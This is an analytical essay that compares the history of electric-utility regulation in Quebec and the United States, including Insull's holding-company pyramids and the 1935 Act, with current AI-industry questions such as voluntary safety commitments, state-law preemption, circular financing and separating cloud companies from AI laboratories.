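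Taschereau then appointed a commission of inquiry under the lawyer Ernest Lapointe. In its 1935 report, the commission advised trying effective regulation before public ownership. It also warned that public ownership would become inevitable if the companies kept their affairs secret and refused to accept that they provided a public service.

The province created a new Electricity Commission that year. Dupré, Patry and Joly (1996) tested its effect in *The Politics and Regulation of Hydroelectricity*, partly with an event study, which measures how investors react to news. A typical event study calculates

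abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α and β describe how the stock usually moves with the market. If a stock with α = 0 and β = 1.2 falls 0.8 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is −2 percent. Investors who expected the commission to cut utilities' profits should have sold their shares. Neither share prices nor later electricity rates gave any sign that the commission was effective.

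In 1944 the government of Adélard Godbout carried out Lapointe's warning. Wilfrid Hamel told the legislature that the company had counted on regulators to take years to value its property and on several levels of courts to delay the result. On April 14 the legislature expropriated Montreal Light and created Hydro-Québec to run it. Time magazine described Montreal Light as a $210 million company. In 1947 Hydro-Québec issued $112 million in bonds to replace the loan it had used to pay shareholders. The difference between the two figures doesn't show how much was confiscated, because a company's total assets include property financed with debt. Owners of two subsidiaries were not paid until 1953.

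Leaving the company alone therefore ended in harsher control, as critics of light regulation would predict, but only after 43 years. At 6 percent interest, a dollar due in 43 years is worth about 8 cents today. An investor who knew in 1901 that Quebec would seize the company without compensation in 1944 would still have valued it at about 92 percent of what a permanent right to operate was worth. A threat that distant gave the company very little reason to lower its rates. Samuel Insull's group in the United States also grew for decades before its collapse brought federal control.

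### The White House accord

American AI policy in 2026 relies heavily on promises. The practice began in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a broader set with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*.)

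Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House added deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, are not among the six.

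This resembles acquiescence only in part. AI developers have no perpetual franchise, and they compete with one another far more than Montreal's utilities did after 1903. The federal government can also act abruptly, as it did in June when it made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. But routine oversight depends on the companies' consent, as it does under acquiescence. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* (2026) quotes Isabelle Freiling, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, who says nobody would let Exxon decide how to regulate oil.

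### Overriding state AI laws

States have gone further than Congress. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. AI companies and their allies want a national law to override such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the industry's largest political network was still campaigning for a national override in the fall of 2026.

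Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, urged a House subcommittee to set a national framework promptly, citing the number of state regulations that AI developers could face. The concern is reasonable for a product sold in every state. Too many local boundaries hurt Britain's electric companies, and Quebec spared Montreal Light that problem by letting it enter towns without their consent. But Quebec did not create a regional regulator strong enough to replace the bargaining power the towns lost. A federal override that replaced state laws with the accord alone would repeat that mistake, while one that included enforceable federal rules would be closer to the state commissions of 1907.

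### Thierer's argument against government control

Thierer made a wider argument in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies and Trump administration officials discussed smaller stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as versions of the same mistake. He argues that they all assume AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, markets discover what works by letting many firms try different things, most of which fail. An official managing the government's investment, he says, would have to decide in advance which firms and technical approaches to support.

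The argument is strong for frontier models, where the lead has changed often and researchers disagree about what to try next. It is weaker in markets that new companies cannot enter. Montreal had a process of discovery in the 1890s, when several companies with different equipment competed for customers, but private mergers ended most of it. Ontario's public system also counts against the claim that government ownership must lead to stagnation, although delivering electricity was a more settled business by 1914 than building AI models is now.

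Thierer opposes a government stake in OpenAI, but he is not arguing for leaving the company alone. He accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulations as better ways to deal with AI's problems. His argument therefore leaves open whether the law should require OpenAI to publish an audit.

### What would show that the promises bind

A promise has little effect if a company would have behaved the same way without it, so the useful evidence comes from cases where keeping it is expensive. Suppose finishing a promised safety test would delay a model by a month and cost its developer $100 million in profit. A developer that cares only about money will keep the promise if

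c < p × L

where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that someone discovers a breach, and L is what the developer then loses. If an auditor has an even chance of noticing, L must exceed $200 million. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation is far too small by itself, though customers and investors might impose a larger loss. Developers may also keep promises because their staff believe in them, but a government can't rely on that for every company.

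Published audits would raise p if they described what the auditors could examine, what they found and what the company changed. A certificate alone would reveal little, since the auditor might have been lenient. If a developer delayed a profitable model because its auditor objected, that would be much better evidence than six companies meeting a deadline for hiring auditors. OpenAI's profit cap is a warning because the company removed it before it had limited anyone's return.

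The alternative to voluntary terms also has to take effect soon enough to be useful. Quebec took nine years to act on Lapointe's warning, and AI companies would replace their models several times in that period. Congress could instead pass rules now that take effect automatically if companies miss a deadline or conceal a failed audit. If Congress overrode state laws without doing this, companies that broke their promises would have less to fear than they do today.

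Investors' reactions offer another test, since Google, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded. If their share prices fell relative to the market on news of stricter audit terms, that would suggest investors expected the terms to cost the companies money. Unchanged prices would be harder to interpret, because investors might already have known the news or thought the audits too cheap to matter to companies of that size. A rise could mean that investors expected the rules to burden smaller competitors more.

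## Holding companies and forced separation

By the 1920s most American states regulated their electric companies but not the holding companies that owned them. A holding company in New York could control a utility in Georgia, choose its managers and sell it engineering services. Because the holding company produced no electricity, it was not legally a utility, and Georgia's commission could not regulate what it charged for those services.

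According to Cudahy and Henderson's *From Insull to Enron* (2005), the number of operating electric companies fell from 6,355 in 1922 to 4,409 in 1927, while the number of holding companies rose from 102 to 180. Pérez-González's *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (2015) cites an estimate that the 40 largest holding companies controlled 89 percent of the country's power output by 1931. One of them, Electric Bond and Share, had more than 150 subsidiaries in 16 states, arranged in at least seven layers.

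Large groups could borrow more cheaply than a small-town utility and could plan a regional network. James Bonbright, an economist who became a leading authority on utility rates, acknowledged these advantages but thought the groups' unsound finances had nearly cancelled them out.

### Fees that no commission could review

A local company might have a rate base of $10 million and an allowed return of 8 percent, or $800,000 a year. Its parent spends $100,000 providing it with engineering and charges it $400,000. The local company records the fee as an operating cost, so its customers pay the fee through their rates. The parent makes $300,000 on the contract, which raises the group's total profit to 11 percent of the rate base. A commission could refuse to count an excessive fee, but the evidence that it was excessive was in the parent's books, often in another state.

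The U.S. Supreme Court opened another gap in 1927. In a case about power that a Rhode Island company sold to Attleboro, Massachusetts, it ruled that states could not regulate wholesale sales across state lines. No federal agency regulated those sales either.

Samuel Insull's brother Martin, who ran the family's largest holding company, thought the critics were complaining about something trivial. *Martin Insull's 1931 PUF article*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, recounts his debate with Bonbright, in which he put the average household's bill at less than 8.5 cents a day, the price of a cigar. But a small bill can still include an overcharge. If the local company in the example collects $4.8 million a year, the parent's $300,000 accounts for about half a cent of that daily bill. Few customers would notice half a cent, but a group with a million customers would collect nearly $2 million a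 year from it.

### Controlling $64 million with $1 million

Holding companies also let a few people control a great deal of other people's money. Suppose an operating company has $64 million in capital. Half of it comes from bonds and preferred stock, which pay a fixed return and carry no votes. The other $32 million is voting stock, and half of that, $16 million, is enough for control. (Strictly, it takes one share more than half.)

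A holding company buys the $16 million of voting stock, and raises the money in the same way, half from non-voting securities and half from voting stock. Control of the holding company therefore costs $4 million. A second holding company buys that $4 million of stock, again with half its capital non-voting, so $1 million controls it and everything below it. The share of capital needed for control is

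½ × ½ = ¼ at each level, and (¼)³ = 1/64 over three levels.

Insull's actual ratio was less extreme. By one estimate, he controlled at least $500 million of assets in 1930 with about $27 million, or roughly $1 for every $19 of assets. Estimates of both figures vary widely because his companies' share prices fluctuated so much.

The same structure magnified gains and losses. The table shows the percentage return on each company's voting stock, assuming that the bonds and preferred stock at every level pay 6 percent and each company passes on everything it earns.

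| Return on the operating company's capital | Operating company's stock | First holding company's stock | Second holding company's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

If r is the percentage return on the operating company's capital, the return on the voting stock after n levels is

6 + 2ⁿ × (r − 6)

so every level doubles the distance from 6 percent. With three levels, the owner at the top earns 22 percent in a good year and gets nothing if r falls below 5.25. With six levels, the owner gets nothing once r drops below about 5.9. The power stations could be solidly profitable at that point, while the company at the top could not pay its bondholders.

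### Insull's collapse

Insull added levels to his pyramid to keep control of it. In late 1927 the Cleveland financier Cyrus Eaton began secretly buying shares in Insull's companies, and by mid-1928 Eaton owned several times as much as Insull. Insull responded by creating Insull Utility Investments, a new holding company above the existing ones. In September 1929 he added another, the Corporation Securities Company of Chicago. The two new companies bought large blocks of each other's stock, which made it harder for an outsider to buy control of either.

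The stock market crashed the next month. At President Hoover's urging, Insull promised to spend $200 million on construction, and he had to borrow much of it. In 1930 he bought out Eaton for $56 million. Chicago's banks could not lend the whole amount, so he borrowed $20 million from New York banks and pledged stock from the two top companies as security. Whenever share prices fell, he had to pledge more. By the end of 1931 the two companies had pledged every share they owned, and the New York banks were in control. The group went into receivership soon afterward.

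Insull had once told *Forbes* that a disastrous slump in the electricity business was "practically inconceivable," and he was nearly right about electricity sales. The industry's revenue fell by only 6 percent in the Depression, while manufacturers' revenue fell by 63 percent. But his group had so much debt that it could not withstand even a small decline.

The group's accounts had made it look stronger than it was. Its companies often paid each other dividends in stock, and the recipients recorded the shares as profit at their market price. In a rising market, the companies could therefore report profits that didn't come from selling electricity. An auditor objected in 1929, but Insull complained and got his way.

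Kshirsagar puts investors' losses above $2 billion, which is probably much too high. Cudahy and Henderson cite a detailed count by Arthur Taylor, who found that the public held $2.65 billion of the group's securities in 1932 and had lost $638 million of it, or 24 percent, when the last reorganization ended in 1946. Investors who had to sell during the panic would have lost far more. Almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts, and investors in the operating companies lost very little. Juries acquitted Insull of every criminal charge.

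### The federal inquiry

A political scandal had set off a federal investigation before the crash. In 1926 Insull gave $125,000 in cash to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the Illinois commission that set Insull's rates. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him. Senator George Norris of Nebraska, who favored public power, argued that the real loser was Insull, who had lost his votes in the Senate. In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the gas and electric groups.

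The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry took seven years and filled 84 volumes. Accountants examined the books of 21 top holding companies, 42 intermediate ones and 96 operating companies. The Commission reported that profits on service contracts had in some cases ranged from 50 percent to more than 300 percent of the cost of the work. It found that some local utilities had signed away so much of their business that state regulators were left with a "hollow corporate shell." It concluded that holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good, and recommended federal taxes on them as its first choice, followed by outright prohibitions.

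The inquiry also covered the industry's publicity, and the Federal Trade Commission (1934) devoted a separate report to it. The main organizer was the National Electric Light Association, the trade group that Insull had led in 1898. In the 1920s its members produced more than 90 percent of the country's electricity. According to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose work DeSmog (2023) summarizes, the association had school and university textbooks rewritten, paid friendly professors and set up groups that posed as ordinary citizens. Its aim was to turn the public against city-owned power. A local utility that counted such publicity as an operating cost could charge its customers for it, including those who wanted the city to take over.

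### The 1935 Act

The Public Utility Holding Company Act required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), file annual reports and get approval before issuing securities. It limited their political activity and required service companies to charge other members of their group no more than cost. A companion law gave federal regulators authority over wholesale sales between states, which closed the Attleboro gap.

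Section 11 went much further. It limited each group to a single connected system in one region and to no more than two layers of companies above any operating utility. Executives called it the "death sentence." The House removed it under industry pressure. Congress restored it after investigators found that the groups had paid for their campaign against the bill with money that regulators let them recover from customers.

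Enforcement was slow. Many groups refused even to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. The SEC invited them to propose their own breakups, but they mostly submitted plans for keeping what they had. The SEC began formal proceedings in 1940. The North American Company fought its breakup order until the Supreme Court upheld Section 11 in 1946. Nearly every group had complied by the early 1950s.

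The Act transformed the ownership of electric companies. In Pérez-González's data, the share of large private electric companies owned by holding companies fell from 86 percent in 1935 to 41 percent in 1955. The share with more than two layers of owners above them fell from over a third to zero. *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010) credits the Act with ending utility pyramids and rejects the common belief that a New Deal tax on dividends was responsible.

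### Streetcars after the breakup

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let a group keep streetcars and other businesses only if they were closely connected with its utility system, and the SEC often decided that transit was not. In Milwaukee, the electric company moved its transit lines into a subsidiary in 1938 and sold that subsidiary in the early 1950s.

Some transit advocates blame this separation for the end of the streetcar. An electric company could use its profits to cover a streetcar line's losses, and had some reason to, because the line bought its power and earned it goodwill among voters. An independent transit company had no such support. National City Lines, a bus operator whose investors included General Motors and Firestone, took over some lines and replaced their streetcars with buses.

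It is hard to give the Act most of the blame for the decline of streetcars, because the SEC did not begin to force sales until the 1940s. Dozens of streetcar systems had failed by 1919, and Seattle's and Detroit's declined in the 1930s under city ownership. Separation probably hastened the closure of some weak lines that an electric company would have kept open. But electricity customers were subsidizing those lines, and many did not ride the streetcar.

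### Did the pyramids harm investors and customers?

In *The Public Utility Pyramids*, Mahoney (2012) tested whether controlling owners used the pyramids to drain money from subsidiaries at the expense of the subsidiaries' other shareholders. If they did, the subsidiaries' share prices should have risen when key votes and other events in Congress made the Act more likely to pass. Instead, the value of both the subsidiaries and the top holding companies fell. Mahoney concludes that the subsidiaries' public shareholders had benefited from having a controlling owner.

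This is good evidence that investors expected the Act to cost them money, but it doesn't show where that money had been coming from. A controlling owner could make a subsidiary more valuable by running it well, or by helping it overcharge its customers. In either case, the subsidiary's share price would fall when Congress threatened to remove the owner. Investors may also have feared the rest of the law, including federal control over new securities. Mahoney's test could cover only subsidiaries with publicly traded shares, and owners may have treated these best.

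Pérez-González used data on 291 electric companies from 1937 to 1960 to study what happened after the breakups. In a simple comparison from before the breakups, holding company subsidiaries produced about 25 percent more output than independent companies did from the same inputs, and charged 23 percent less. Subsidiaries with four or more layers of companies above them lacked most of that advantage.

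To separate the effect of independence from other differences between companies, Pérez-González used the rule that each group had to be in one region. Companies in the most scattered groups were nearly three times as likely to become independent as those in the most compact groups, whether or not they were well run. Becoming independent raised a company's operating return on assets by 3 to 4 percentage points, from an average of about 9 percent, and reduced the electricity it lost between the power station and the customer by about a fifth. Prices changed little on average but fell at companies whose parents had fought the Act in court, which suggests those parents had been defending overcharges.

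The results depend on scattered companies having no other reason to improve. That is doubtful, because many of the subsidiaries farthest from their parent companies were in states such as Texas and Florida that grew quickly after the war, and a growing utility can use its plant more fully whoever owns it. Controlling for company size reduced the estimated gain in output, though the gain in efficiency remained. Still, the industry had predicted that separation would destroy it, and there is no sign that the separated companies suffered.

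Congress repealed the Act in August 2005 through an energy bill that gave federal regulators access to holding companies' books and more power over mergers, but dropped the limits on layers and regions. Supporters of repeal said that modern securities law already protected investors and that the old rules kept money out of the industry. Cudahy and Henderson argued that year that officials rarely enforce financial rules during a boom because nobody wants the blame for ending it.

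### Circular financing in AI

AI companies increasingly invest in their own customers. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, have put money into OpenAI, which needs the kinds of chips and data centers they sell. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit. Overall, it has spent $3 billion in cash and received a share of the laboratory.

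That may be a sensible trade. If the laboratory's customers eventually pay enough for its models, the chip maker earns a return on its stake and has a regular buyer. But if investors value the chip maker at 20 times its profit, the deal adds $140 billion to its market value before anyone outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and the future orders. Insull's companies had a similar weakness, because they counted one another's stock as profit.

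The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and puts their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. A year earlier, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) quoted the Bank's warning that closer ties among AI firms could increase lenders' losses if share prices fell.

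The Bank is especially concerned about special purpose vehicles, companies that exist to own and finance a particular project. Suppose one raises $1 billion from shareholders and $9 billion from lenders to build a data center. A cloud company leases the building and guarantees that it will be worth at least $6 billion when the lease ends. The cloud company may not have to report the $9 billion as its own debt, but if demand for AI drops, it may have to pay on the guarantee just as its other income falls. An investor who wanted to know how much the cloud company really owed would have to find every lease and guarantee, much as Insull's investors would have had to trace loans through layers of companies.

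### Pyramids and supply contracts

These arrangements differ in how much control they give.

| Link in AI | Control | Closest utility parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Google owns Google DeepMind | Complete | A company that owned both streetcars and lighting |
| A cloud company owns part of a laboratory and rents computing to it | Some influence, often with few votes or none | An electric company with shares in a large customer |
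| A chip maker invests in companies that buy its chips | Usually little | Equipment makers that accepted utilities' stock as payment |
| A special purpose vehicle borrows against a cloud company's lease | Through the contract | A heavily indebted subsidiary |

AI companies distribute votes in almost the opposite way from a holding-company pyramid. Insull's outside investors supplied most of the money and had little say, while he kept control with a small investment. In AI, the large investor often gives up the votes. In 2025 Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic but had no votes or board seat. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the reorganization that October, but OpenAI's nonprofit, with a slightly smaller stake, appointed the board.

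Ownership also overlaps in ways it did not in Insull's group. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, and no single person can give orders to the whole network. Most links between cloud companies and laboratories are therefore closer to supply contracts with an investment attached. They can still restrict competition, since a cloud company that owns part of a laboratory has a reason to supply scarce chips to that laboratory before its rivals.

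The chip makers' investments deserve watching because some utility holding companies began in much the same way. Early electric companies were short of cash, so manufacturers accepted their stock as payment for generators. General Electric set up Electric Bond and Share in 1905 to hold these securities, and thirty years later it was one of the largest holding-company pyramids in the country. Nvidia's investments may not develop the same way, but a regulator could tell if they were starting to by checking whether its stakes came with votes, board seats or promises to buy only its chips.

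### Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories

Narechania and Sitaraman have proposed structural separation for AI, including a rule that would bar companies that own cloud platforms from developing models. This would remove a cloud company's reason to favor its own laboratory. It would also be easier to enforce than a duty to treat customers equally, because a regulator would not have to compare the price, speed and waiting time each customer got. Google would have to sell or spin off either DeepMind or its cloud business, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models.

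Separation can raise prices when both companies have market power. Suppose customers would use 10 million units of AI work if it were free, and a million fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $2 in computing. A single company that owned both the cloud and the model would maximize its profit by charging $6 and selling 4 million units. If a cloud company and an AI laboratory split the business, the cloud company would maximize its own profit by charging the laboratory $6 a unit. The laboratory would then add its margin and charge $8, and customers would buy only 2 million units. Customers would pay more, and the total profit would fall from $16 million to $12 million.

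This problem disappears if cloud companies compete until they charge the laboratory close to $2, because the laboratory will then choose $6 by itself. The case for separation is therefore stronger where cloud companies compete for laboratories' business. But laboratories need the protection less there, because they can more easily leave a cloud company that mistreats them.

Defenders of integration also argue that it pays for frontier research. Google can support DeepMind with profits from search advertising for years before a model earns back its cost, and it can design chips and models to suit each other. An independent laboratory has to persuade investors each time it needs money. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a laboratory can reach the frontier without belonging to a cloud company, but both have relied on investment from cloud companies. A rule that banned those investments as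 well as ownership could leave the independent laboratories weaker.

The electric companies that left their holding-company groups after 1935 did not have trouble raising money. Pérez-González found no consistent change in how much they borrowed, and they became more profitable. But they were easy to finance because they had captive customers and rates that covered their costs, which an AI laboratory that spends more than it earns does not have.

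A later separation in electricity was less successful. From the 1990s, about half the states opened their electricity markets to competition, and many utilities there gave up their power stations. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) reports that households in deregulated states now pay 6 percent more than those elsewhere. Many of those states started with high prices, so the comparison makes the reform look worse than it was. Still, the large savings its supporters promised have not appeared.

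A separation rule for AI would also need a workable definition of a cloud company. Anthropic and SpaceX are now among the ten largest cloud providers by revenue. If selling access to a model over the internet counts as cloud computing, the rule would prohibit a lab from selling its own work. A narrower rule could cover only companies that rent out chips. SpaceX would then have to choose between its models and the data centers it rents to Anthropic.

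Minority stakes are another likely loophole. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced, mainly to stop them from favoring their own coal mines. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a separate company in which it owned stock. A rule that stopped Amazon from running an AI laboratory but let it buy 49 percent of one would invite the same evasion. Congress could instead let cloud companies invest in laboratories without getting voting rights or exclusive supply terms, and require them to publish what they charge the laboratories they partly own. Those laboratories would keep a source of money, and competing laboratories could see whether their rivals were getting a better price.
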